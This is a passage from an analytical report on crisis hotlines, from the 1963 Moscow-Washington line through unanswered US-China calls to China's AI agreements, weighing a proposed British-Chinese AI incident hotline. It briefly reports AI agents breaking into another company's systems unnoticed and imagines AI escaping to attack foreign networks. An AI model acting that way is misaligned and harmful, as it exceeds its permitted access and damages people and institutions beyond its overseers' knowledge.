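Asking for evidence also carries a risk, because an innocent government that answers the phone but finds none could end up looking worse. In the invented example, an innocent government fails to find evidence 40% of the time and a guilty one fails to fake it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, British officials would get no evidence in 280 where the government is innocent and 270 where it is guilty, so getting none would raise their suspicion from 30% to about 49%. A government might have nothing to send because it is hiding something, or because the company responsible hasn't yet noticed what its AI has done, as was the case with OpenAI on 16 July. The people at both ends of the line would need to allow several days for a search, and ministers would need to be willing to wait.

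## What did nuclear hotlines achieve?

The best-documented crisis line has connected Moscow and Washington since 1963. It showed that two hostile governments can exchange messages within minutes if they prepare for it. It is much harder to establish whether those messages ever prevented a war.

### The letter that took twelve hours

The line grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated largely by letter through slow diplomatic channels. Processing one 3,000-word message from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), and a second, tougher message arrived before Washington had answered the first. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers making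 decisions from two contradictory letters while guessing at what Moscow wanted. At one point Khrushchev broadcast his reply on Radio Moscow rather than wait for diplomats to deliver it.

Slow communication was only part of the problem. Khrushchev had falsely promised Kennedy that he would put no missiles in Cuba. Simon and Simon (2020) argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that this deception had discredited every existing channel between the two men, so they needed a new one that both could trust.

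Thomas Schelling, an American theorist of nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had already proposed a direct line to American officials in 1958. The two governments were discussing one by the spring of 1962, but the talks stalled until the crisis gave both sides a reason to finish. They signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward". The Republican Party's 1964 platform complained that he had opened a hotline with "a sworn enemy" before "a proven friend".

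It took a near miss to get the first hotline built, even though both leaders already liked the idea. Metreweli is asking Britain and China to agree on one without having had a similar scare.

### Teleprinters, cables and Shakespeare

The Moscow-Washington hotline, shown in films as a red telephone, has always carried text, which gives recipients time to think. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that its designers rejected voice because telephone calls invite hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation.

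The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) between the two governments set out the details in a short annex. Each side would write in its own language and leave the translation to the other, so the Americans sent Moscow four sets of teleprinters for English, and the Soviets sent Washington four sets for Russian. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. A bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen, and on another occasion a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

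The two governments encrypted their messages with single-use random keys, which they exchanged on tapes through their embassies. This kept outsiders from reading or forging messages, and neither government had to reveal its secret encryption methods to the other.

Operators tested the line every hour, the Americans in even hours and the Soviets in odd ones. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. American staff avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* in case the Soviets took a story about a foolish bear as a comment on Russia.

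The memorandum also made each government responsible for keeping its end working and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. But it gave almost no guidance on when to use the line, beyond "in time of emergency". This was deliberate, as American negotiators had argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every suitable situation in advance. The two governments did not agree on some specific occasions until 1971, when they accepted duties that included notifying each other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear incident that could raise the risk of war. Metreweli did not say what would justify a call either, but the two superpowers managed for eight years without settling that question, so the omission is less of a defect than it might seem.

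They also agreed in 1971 to add satellite links, which came into service in 1978. Under the 1971 *Annex to the Agreement*, they kept the old circuits until the new ones worked and both sides agreed to retire the old ones. In the 1980s they added fax machines, which could send maps and pictures, and in 2008 they moved to email.

### Six days in June 1967

For almost four years the line carried little except tests and New Year greetings. In May 1967, Egypt expelled United Nations troops from the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States supported Israel, so a war could have drawn in both superpowers. But neither used the hotline in the three weeks before Israel attacked on 5 June.

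That morning the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the line's first substantive message, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He asked several times whether President Lyndon Johnson was at the other end. Johnson was not, because the American terminal was in the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had the line extended to the White House when he learned this, according to The Liberty Incident, a website that publishes the declassified messages. Hourly tests over four years had shown that the machines worked, but evidently nobody had practised getting a message to the president.

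Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. In the first, Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting and asked Johnson to restrain Israel. Johnson replied that he was using all his influence to end the war and hoped the Soviets would support a ceasefire at the UN Security Council.

On 6 June Kosygin demanded a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. In his answer, Johnson also objected to Soviet press reports that American forces had joined the attack. He told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, whose crews had seen no American aircraft taking part, and the Soviet media dropped the accusation. When Egypt's ambassador repeated it, Kosygin rejected it, citing both Soviet intelligence and Johnson's personal assurance. Johnson's denial was useful mainly because Kosygin's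 own navy could check it.

Even this success was incomplete. Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge at the UN.

The diplomats in New York caused another difficulty that day. Johnson and Kosygin took hours to answer each other, and meanwhile the Soviet ambassador to the UN accepted a ceasefire without any withdrawal. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later recalled that Kosygin now wanted to get away from that position, according to a note published with Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. The Americans decided to take advantage of the Soviet ambassador's acceptance. Simon and Simon read Kosygin's message differently, as a plain acceptance of the deal. On either account, the hotline was of limited use because Kosygin could not keep up with what his ambassador was doing at the UN.

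The line was most useful on 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent planes towards it. The Soviets could have taken the planes for the start of American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told senators in a closed session that the government had used the line "for the purpose for which it was invented".

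### The ultimatum of 10 June

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. Israel was still advancing into Syria despite the ceasefire. He wrote that if the fighting did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military", which could lead to a clash between the superpowers and "a grave catastrophe". In the White House Situation Room, Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that the word "military" was there, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He could check the original wording because each side wrote in its own language.

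The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times of that morning's messages. The Soviets sent the ultimatum at 8:48, and Johnson had a translation 17 minutes later. Kosygin's other two messages took 21 minutes and 12 minutes to reach him. In 1962, a letter from Khrushchev had taken more than 12 hours, but the comparison overstates the hotline's advantage in speed, because that letter ran to 3,000 words and none of the 1967 hotline messages exceeded 500.

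Johnson replied, without making a threat, that he was pressing Israel to stop and that it seemed to be complying. He asked Kosygin to help reach the Syrian government, which no longer had relations with Washington. Away from the hotline, he ordered the American fleet to move closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day. Thompson concluded that the crisis showed how important it was for the president "to keep his cool", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

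Leaders of both countries later used the line to apply pressure as well as to reassure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow to "keep up the pressure", as he put it in his memoirs. President Jimmy Carter said he had sent the toughest message of his presidency over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

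In the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent each other 30 messages, only eight by hotline. Ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster by then. Brezhnev used those channels for the most dangerous message of the war, which raised the possibility of the Soviet Union sending troops to the Middle East on its own. The United States responded by putting its forces on higher alert. Two days later, Brezhnev went back to the hotline to ask Nixon to keep his promises.

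### Britain's own line, and lines for routine business

Britain set up a direct line to Moscow in 1967, a year after France. Both were American allies and could have relied on Washington to pass on messages, but they evidently wanted to speak for themselves. This is a precedent for a line between London and Beijing, and it counters the objection that only superpowers need hotlines, but it is little evidence that such a line would help. Simon and Simon noted in 2020 that the eight leader-to-leader hotlines other than the one between Moscow and Washington still needed study.

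In 1985 William Ury, who wanted governments to go "beyond the hotline", proposed a joint centre for controlling crises. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and communicate with each other without involving a president. The centres came to handle the notifications required by more than 16 arms control agreements.

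Most of this traffic is routine, which is probably an advantage. People who exchange messages every week learn whether the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. They can also ask about something odd without causing alarm, whereas everyone who sees a message on the leaders' line knows that something is badly wrong.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their crisis communications to cyber incidents. In October 2016 President Barack Obama reportedly used a hotline to warn Moscow against interfering in the coming American election. The warning was meant to deter Russia rather than clear up a misunderstanding, since his government had already publicly accused Russia of hacking American political organisations. Outsiders can't tell whether it worked, because they don't know what Russia would otherwise have done on election day.

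### Did the line prevent escalation?

Johnson thought the hotline had helped. When he met Kosygin two weeks after the 1967 war, he praised him for starting the exchange and said they had "managed to alleviate the situation". But both men had an interest in believing they had handled the crisis well.

Schelling made a broader case for hotlines, arguing that two governments might need to talk even after a war had begun, to agree on limits or to stop it, and might have no way to do so unless someone had arranged one beforehand. Miller quotes his view that probably no single measure mattered more to arms control. But Desmond Ball, a strategic analyst who wanted a better hotline, concluded in 1991 that the existing one could not have survived a nuclear exchange.

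Simon and Simon suggested in 2020 that leaders used the line to ask a rival to trust them for the length of the crisis, and to offer the same in return. They argued that if speed had been its only merit, leaders would have had little reason to keep using it once other channels were as fast. This appeal for trust could work when both leaders saw the situation as a crisis, kept their messages private and had little personal trust to draw on. The trust did not last long if deeds failed to match words, as when Israel kept fighting after Johnson had promised to restrain it.

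In 2017 the same two scholars were much more sceptical. They concluded that Moscow had treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, and had used it to gain time, assign blame and make threats. They also thought it was a poor channel for negotiation, and so fast that leaders could act before useful information arrived by slower routes. On 10 June 1967, for example, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had orders to find out informally how the Americans would react if the Soviets intervened, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time he had lunch with his American contact.

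The two articles even differ over Kosygin's first message. In 2017 Simon and Simon found it vague and lacking in urgency, and suspected that the Soviets had drafted it before the war to distract Washington while their allies fought on. Three years later they treated it as the beginning of a more trusting exchange. The evidence about Soviet motives must be thin if the same researchers can read one short message so differently, and they acknowledge that Soviet records are scarce.

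There are also very few cases to learn from. Historians know of 11 times either side used the line during the Cold War, and the 2020 article examines two. Simon and Simon chose those two partly because they ended peacefully, so the cases cannot show how often a hotline fails. Nobody can test how June 1967 would have gone without the hotline. The Cuban crisis had ended peacefully without one, and each superpower already had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war. The final crisis in 1967 also eased partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted.

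Miller seems about right to call the hotline a conduit whose messages can calm or inflame, and to support keeping it as insurance. The records from 1967 show that it helped Johnson explain the flights to the *Liberty* and correct a false story about American aircraft, but not that either the flights or the story would otherwise have led to war. Still, a hotline costs very little, so preventing even one rare disaster would make it worth having.

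### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Written messages, translation by the receiving side, a backup route and constant testing would be as useful on an AI hotline between London and Beijing as they were on the 1963 line. Exchanging encryption keys in person may be even more valuable now, because an AI that can imitate a minister's voice still cannot guess a random key that two embassies have delivered by hand.

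The bigger differences are in what officials could tell each other over the line. In 1967 Johnson could tell Kosygin what American aircraft were doing because he commanded them. Only a few states had nuclear weapons, and their governments kept them under close control. But companies build the most capable AI models, so a prime minister might first learn about an incident from the foreign official calling to complain. Even the company may not know yet, as OpenAI did not when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

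AI activity is also harder to observe. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch and show where it came from, but an attack by AI agents may go unnoticed for days and pass through computers in several countries. Soviet ships could look for American planes, so Kosygin could check Johnson's account against what his own forces had seen. A Chinese official who received a British account of an AI incident might have only records supplied by Britain to check it against.

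AI models are also harder to track than missiles because they can be copied. A government can discover that a warhead has been stolen by counting its stockpile. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice, and anyone can download an open-weight model without stealing it. The other side therefore learns much less from a notice that a model exists, or that its developer has withdrawn it, than it would from a notice about a missile.

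Governments may have more time to decide in an AI crisis than in a nuclear one. A missile fired from one superpower could reach the other in about half an hour, so the 17 minutes Kosygin's ultimatum took to reach Johnson would have used up more than half of that time. AI agents can do damage faster than a missile can arrive, but a government deciding whether to retaliate for a cyberattack is not under pressure to act before a second attack destroys its forces, so it can usually take some days to ask questions.

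The closest Cold War parallel to an AI incident is probably Israel's part in the wars of 1967 and 1973. Moscow held Washington responsible for the actions of an ally that Washington could influence but did not command. Johnson made promises on Israel's behalf and lost some of Kosygin's trust when Israel did not keep them. A British or Chinese leader who promised that an AI attack would stop could be in the same position, because they might depend on a company to find the cause and shut it down. Johnson could press the Israeli prime minister to stop, and a government can give orders to a company within its borders. But if the attack came from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the leaders might not know whom to press.

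## Why have hotlines with China often gone unanswered?

The United States has had a direct line to China's leaders since 1998 and another to its defence ministry since 2008. American officials have called during several of the tensest moments since then and got no answer. A British AI hotline would also depend on the Chinese government answering, so this record is probably a better guide to Metreweli's proposal than the messages between Washington and Moscow.

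### The lines on paper

Like the Moscow line, the line between the American and Chinese presidents followed a scare. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the talks on it to the 1996 confrontation between the two countries in the Taiwan Strait. President Bill Clinton and the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, agreed on the link in 1997, the date that *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) gives for it. FAS, an American scientists' association, dates the signed agreement to April 1998, when the two foreign ministers announced the line. It was meant to let the leaders talk "rapidly, directly and candidly" when they needed to. As far as Walker and Facini could tell in 2022, they had never used it.

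The defence telephone link took longer to arrange. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* describes years of talks before the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry agreed on the link on 29 February 2008. President George W. Bush had raised it with his counterpart, Hu Jintao, the previous September. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line* (2009) said it would help the militaries "make contact quickly, clarify issues and avoid miscalculations". The two sides added video in 2015.

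Two more specialised lines followed, one for space launches and debris and one for cybercrime and other cyber problems. Walker and Facini date both to the 1990s in their table, apparently by mistake, since their notes cite a November 2015 *Financial Times* report on the new space line. Freeman and McFarland date the cyber line to 2016.

The two countries also signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings, not a hotline, at which officers discuss how to keep ships and aircraft from colliding.

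### Belgrade, Hainan and a seized drone

The hotline between the American and Chinese leaders was about a year old when American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island with 24 people aboard. China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, according to Freeman and McFarland. President Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach President Jiang, according to a Dr Green quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. That figure comes from one man speaking about 22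 years later, so it is less certain than the ambassador's wait. The defence link did not exist yet, and the maritime agreement had shown its limits within three years, as the South China Morning Post noted.

In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship's crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. The defence link had been open for years by then, but apparently neither side used it.

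### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, tried to reach their Chinese counterparts but could not. Beijing also suspended the maritime safety meetings and, according to USIP, a research institute funded by Congress, the yearly talks on defence policy. Suspending these scheduled meetings did not cut the phone lines, but calls failed again in the next crisis.

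On 28 January 2023 the American military detected a Chinese balloon over Alaska. It drifted across Canada and the United States for a week before an Air Force fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a think tank that interviewed 33 former Biden administration officials, the Pentagon quickly concluded that the balloon had gone off course by accident, but thought its operators then used it to spy on nuclear missile sites. Austin and Milley asked repeatedly to speak to their Chinese counterparts. One former official said the Chinese side declined because "the atmosphere wasn't conducive".

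Austin tried the defence link again shortly after the balloon came down, and China refused that call too. Its defence ministry said publicly that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

Chinese officials did use working-level channels that week to insist that the balloon was civilian and to ask the Americans not to overreact by shooting it down. But the people with military authority would not talk. After the Americans shot the balloon down, Beijing also cut off Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador, for about three months.

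### Talking again

American sanctions on China's new defence minister, General Li Shangfu, became another obstacle that spring. Beijing wanted Washington to lift them before high-level military contact resumed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Beijing removed the obstacle when it dismissed Li in October. The following month, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to restore the military talks, about 15 months after China had suspended them.

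The recovery was uneven. The two sides agreed in August 2024 to hold calls between military commanders, Semafor reported. That September, the American commander in the Pacific spoke by video with his counterpart in southern China. In November, China's defence minister turned down a meeting with Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called this the first breakdown in a year.

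By July 2026 a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, described military communication with China as "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). During his state visit to Washington in September, Xi called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises (Geo News, *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis*, 2026). The two militaries then promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The same statement includes the agreement to set up an AI incident channel. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management seemed meant to make the calmer relationship last (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

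U.S. and Chinese officers and officials met twice in November. In Washington they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Shanghai they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

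The Washington talks are supposed to be annual. The Star's *China-US tension* (2020) reported that the group first met in October 2020, but a Chinese spokesman quoted in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) called the November 2026 meeting the fourth. The group, which is meant to prevent crises, had evidently missed several years, including some of the worst ones.

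Washington has sometimes been slower than Beijing. In mid-November, disagreements inside the American administration were slowing talks on the memorandum, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a summary of a Hong Kong newspaper report by the Russian magazine Профиль. Neither government appears to have announced a signing before Metreweli spoke.

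Even a signed memorandum would be little evidence that Beijing will answer a hotline in the next crisis. Freeman and McFarland point out that Beijing has often negotiated new arrangements after a quarrel. The defence link followed a year of friction over a Chinese anti-satellite test and a cancelled port visit. Two agreements in 2014, on giving notice of major military activities and on behaviour during encounters, followed an American indictment of Chinese hackers. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing finds the negotiations useful for repairing relations but doubts that quick communication helps in most crises.

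### Who may pick up the telephone

Calls go unanswered partly because a Chinese official who takes an American call too early runs a personal risk. Freeman and McFarland write that information in the Chinese system flows mainly downwards, and that a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government may be accused of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait for the top leaders to settle on a response, which can take days. According to the Carnegie study, some Americans also thought Chinese officers feared looking ineffective if they passed on a complaint and Washington ignored it.

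The procedure is slow even when nobody is afraid. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes four steps: one side gives notice that it wants to talk, the other agrees, they schedule the call, and they speak. Chinese officials need approval at each step, and the rules allow 48 hours for a response.

Slow decision-making explains the 12-hour delay in 2001 quite well, and perhaps the first days of the balloon affair. According to the Carnegie study, Xi probably did not know about the balloon beforehand, so his subordinates would have had no agreed account to give. But slow decision-making can't explain why Burns had to wait three months, or why military talks stopped for 15 months. It also doesn't fit August 2022 well, because Pelosi's plans had been public for about two weeks when she landed, which gave China's leaders plenty of time to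 decide what their generals could say.

### "Seatbelts for speeders"

Chinese officials gave the Biden administration a different reason. They said better crisis communication would embolden the United States to act more aggressively, and that the United States could best reduce the danger by withdrawing its forces from the region.

Beijing wants fewer American surveillance flights near its coast, which gives it a reason to leave the risk of a crisis in place. Each flight carries some risk of a collision, and a collision might start a war. If a quick call could reliably settle the matter, the flights would be less dangerous and American planners might order more of them. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations". Hu Bo of Peking University writes that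 major powers use crisis management to prevent incidents, but also to limit the adversary with little sacrifice and keep their own freedom of action.

This position has some logic, although it means accepting a greater risk of accidental war to discourage behaviour that Beijing dislikes. It fits the collision near Hainan, where the American plane was doing the kind of work China wanted to stop. It also helps explain why China was slow to agree to hotlines.

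The theory that Beijing leaves calls unanswered to avoid encouraging surveillance of the Chinese coast doesn't fit the balloon incident. The balloon was a Chinese craft over American territory, so taking Austin's call would hardly have encouraged such surveillance. The theory also fits poorly with the bombing in Belgrade, thousands of miles from China. A defender could reply that Beijing refuses calls everywhere to keep up a reputation for refusing them, but the theory would then explain any unanswered call.

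Hu favours adding a line between regional military commanders, and another Chinese scholar, Liu Mei, has proposed one between the coast guards. So some Chinese experts support hotlines even though they share the suspicion of American motives.

### Silence as a message

Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". Wang presents this as pressure that prevents accidental escalation, whereas American officials tend to think silence makes escalation more likely. Burns said that China "turns access on and off as punishment or reward", and that all his predecessors had experienced this.

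The long silences of 2022 and 2023 fit this account best. China came close to admitting as much in its statement about the "proper atmosphere", since an overloaded bureaucracy would have no reason to mention the atmosphere. The demand over Li's sanctions also makes sense if Beijing regarded a conversation as something Washington had to earn.

The call that worked, in the autumn of 2020, supports this too. Beijing feared that President Donald Trump might attack China before the American election. Milley used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming, and the Chinese seemed to welcome the call. Milley knew what to say because retired officers and other unofficial go-betweens had already told the Pentagon about Chinese worries. The Jamestown Foundation study infers that Beijing answers when it takes the danger of escalation seriously, and that its silence means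 it sees no immediate threat.

That inference is risky to rely on during a crisis. A call may go unanswered because the people at the other end are angry, unworried or still arguing about what to say. A minister deciding whether to retaliate could not tell which, though historians might be able to later.

### The wrong contact

Washington may also have been calling the wrong office. The Chinese defence minister sits outside the military chain of command and mostly conducts diplomacy. Real authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. American officials wanted their defence secretary to deal with the commission's senior vice chairman as well as with the minister, but China refused. The dispute was still unresolved in May 2026, when Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, went to China with the president but apparently held no separate meeting with the minister. CSIS's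 *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that Washington didn't want to imply that the two men were equals.

Some Chinese scholars think the mistake goes deeper than protocol. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, write that such measures cannot resolve the "more fundamental contradictions between both sides". In this view, Washington should first accept China's political system and respect what Beijing calls its core interests, and safer encounters will follow. Hu Bo adds that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot be as open as they were. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts building and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring the other side.

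Meetings between senior officials worked better than hotlines. In May 2023, while the defence ministers were not speaking, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna. One official estimated that they and a few aides talked for more than 15 hours over two days. Four more meetings followed, and the one in Malta helped prepare the Woodside summit. Both men reported directly to their presidents, and they announced nothing until they had finished. An older precedent is the regular talks the two countries began in the 1950s, when they did not recognise each other. Freeman and McFarland report that these talks may have been little more than organised shouting, but are credited with lowering the risk of war more than once.

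Quiet meetings are a poor substitute for a hotline, though. The Vienna meeting took months to arrange, and its purpose was to explain each side's intentions, not to find out who is attacking a power station.

Slow decisions probably explain the first hours or days of a typical silence, and deliberate signalling the weeks after that. China's fear of encouraging American operations explains its general lack of enthusiasm for hotlines better than it explains any particular missed call. The evidence is biased, however, because most accounts come from frustrated American officials, and the Chinese scholars who explain the silences did not make those decisions. Routine calls that went well would also attract less attention.

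### China's lines with India, Russia and others, and none with Britain

The clearest contrast is on China's border with India, where at least six hotlines connect local commanders. According to the Jamestown Foundation study, these are the only Chinese lines that work immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. The officers at each end can see the ground they are discussing, and they handle small incidents that need no decision from Beijing. The lines are also unlikely to encourage either army to come closer, because both are already at the border. Some of these lines existed in June 2020 but did not prevent a brawl in the Galwan valley that killed at least 24 soldiers.

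Political relations seem to matter more than equipment in whether China answers hotline calls. In 2023, when its relations with the Philippines were bad, China left calls on an existing line unanswered. It has also agreed on a naval hotline with Vietnam, at a time of good relations. China's first leaders' line opened with Russia in May 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The two countries' defence ministries added their own in 2008 and have reportedly used it.

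Britain probably has no such line to China. Walker and Facini's 2022 survey of publicly known hotlines between nuclear-armed states includes British lines to Washington and Moscow but none to Beijing, and the Jamestown Foundation's 2024 table of China's military hotlines lists none with Britain either. A secret line could exist, but if there is none, Metreweli was proposing that the first one be for AI emergencies, which neither government has much practice handling.

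### Would an AI incident be different?

An AI incident need not involve a warship or spy plane near China. That removes much of the "seatbelts" objection, particularly for Britain, which sends forces to the region only occasionally. But Beijing could raise a version of it if a foreign company's AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers. It might suspect that a hotline would let the company's government explain away each accident without making anyone more careful.

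In an AI crisis, Chinese officials would still need approval from the top, and the problem might even be worse. An official asked about an AI attack would have to find out both which company was involved and what the leadership wanted to say. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before their first AI crisis. Regular contact might help, because officials could get permission in advance to exchange simple facts.

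Keeping an AI hotline off military matters would not stop China from closing it to signal displeasure. When China suspended military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against illegal drugs. It could just as easily close an AI line over a British statement about Taiwan or Hong Kong.

The 2023 balloon incident is the most worrying precedent, because the Chinese military refused to talk by telephone and the incident resembled one that AI could cause. The balloon crossed a border, apparently by accident, and the leaders in Beijing may not have known about it. The United States had to decide quickly whether it was dangerous. Britain would be in roughly the same position if a Chinese company's AI agents broke into a British network.

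If the victim were Chinese and Beijing feared that a foreign government was behind the attack, it might want to talk, as it did in 2020 when it feared an American attack. But it also refused calls in 1999, after American bombs hit its embassy. China has gone silent both when it was the injured party and when it had something to explain, so British officials should treat an unanswered call as very weak evidence of guilt.

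## What had China already agreed with the West on AI?

Before Metreweli's call, China had joined Western governments in several statements about the dangers of AI, starting in 2023. In September 2026 it also agreed with the United States to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these agreements was a treaty, and hardly any required governments to do anything new.

### The Bletchley Declaration

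On 1 November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration at the Bletchley Park summit, which Metreweli cited in Doha. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that the models' developers had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

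The commitments were much weaker than the warning. The governments resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. They also promised to meet again. A government could honour these commitments without telling anyone about an accident or letting any outsider examine a model.

On the summit's second day, Britain, the United States and a smaller group of mostly Western governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of that agreement, so Bletchley is a poor precedent for the testing that Metreweli wanted, though a good one for getting China to acknowledge a danger. The summit's most lasting product was probably an international scientific report on AI risks, which gave officials in London and Beijing a common description of the dangers. The Canadian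 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, and its advisory panel included a Chinese nominee.

In 2024 China and the United States co-sponsored each other's non-binding AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution was on safe AI, and the Chinese one was on helping poorer countries to use the technology. China also signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

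### Geneva and Lima

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides made no binding commitments, issued no joint statement, and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

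Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government's account included this too. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar nuclear pledge in 2022, so China accepted a position that Britain already held.

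The Lima statement is the clearest limit on AI that an American and a Chinese president have endorsed, but it is narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that might be used to detect incoming missiles. Under the statement, a leader who launched because an AI system misidentified a satellite as a warhead would still be in control. Neither country offered the other a way to check its compliance. The statement was probably also easy to agree to, since leaders rarely want to hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

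Experts had already discussed some of these issues in unofficial talks. Scholars from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been discussing military AI since 2019, including the danger it posed to nuclear command systems. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined other scientists at Ditchley Park in calling for coordinated global action against uncontrolled frontier AI. It is hard to say how much these meetings influenced the official texts. Negotiators would already have been working on the Bletchley text when the scientists met at Ditchley. The Brookings and Tsinghua talks more plausibly influenced the nuclear statement, because the scholars had spent five years on the subject and some had held senior posts in government or the armed forces.

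### A near miss and an American offer

President Trump revived the official talks. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how useful the new channels would be.

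The US and China were not very friendly in the weeks before Xi's return visit to Washington. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The next day, the news carried a warning from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

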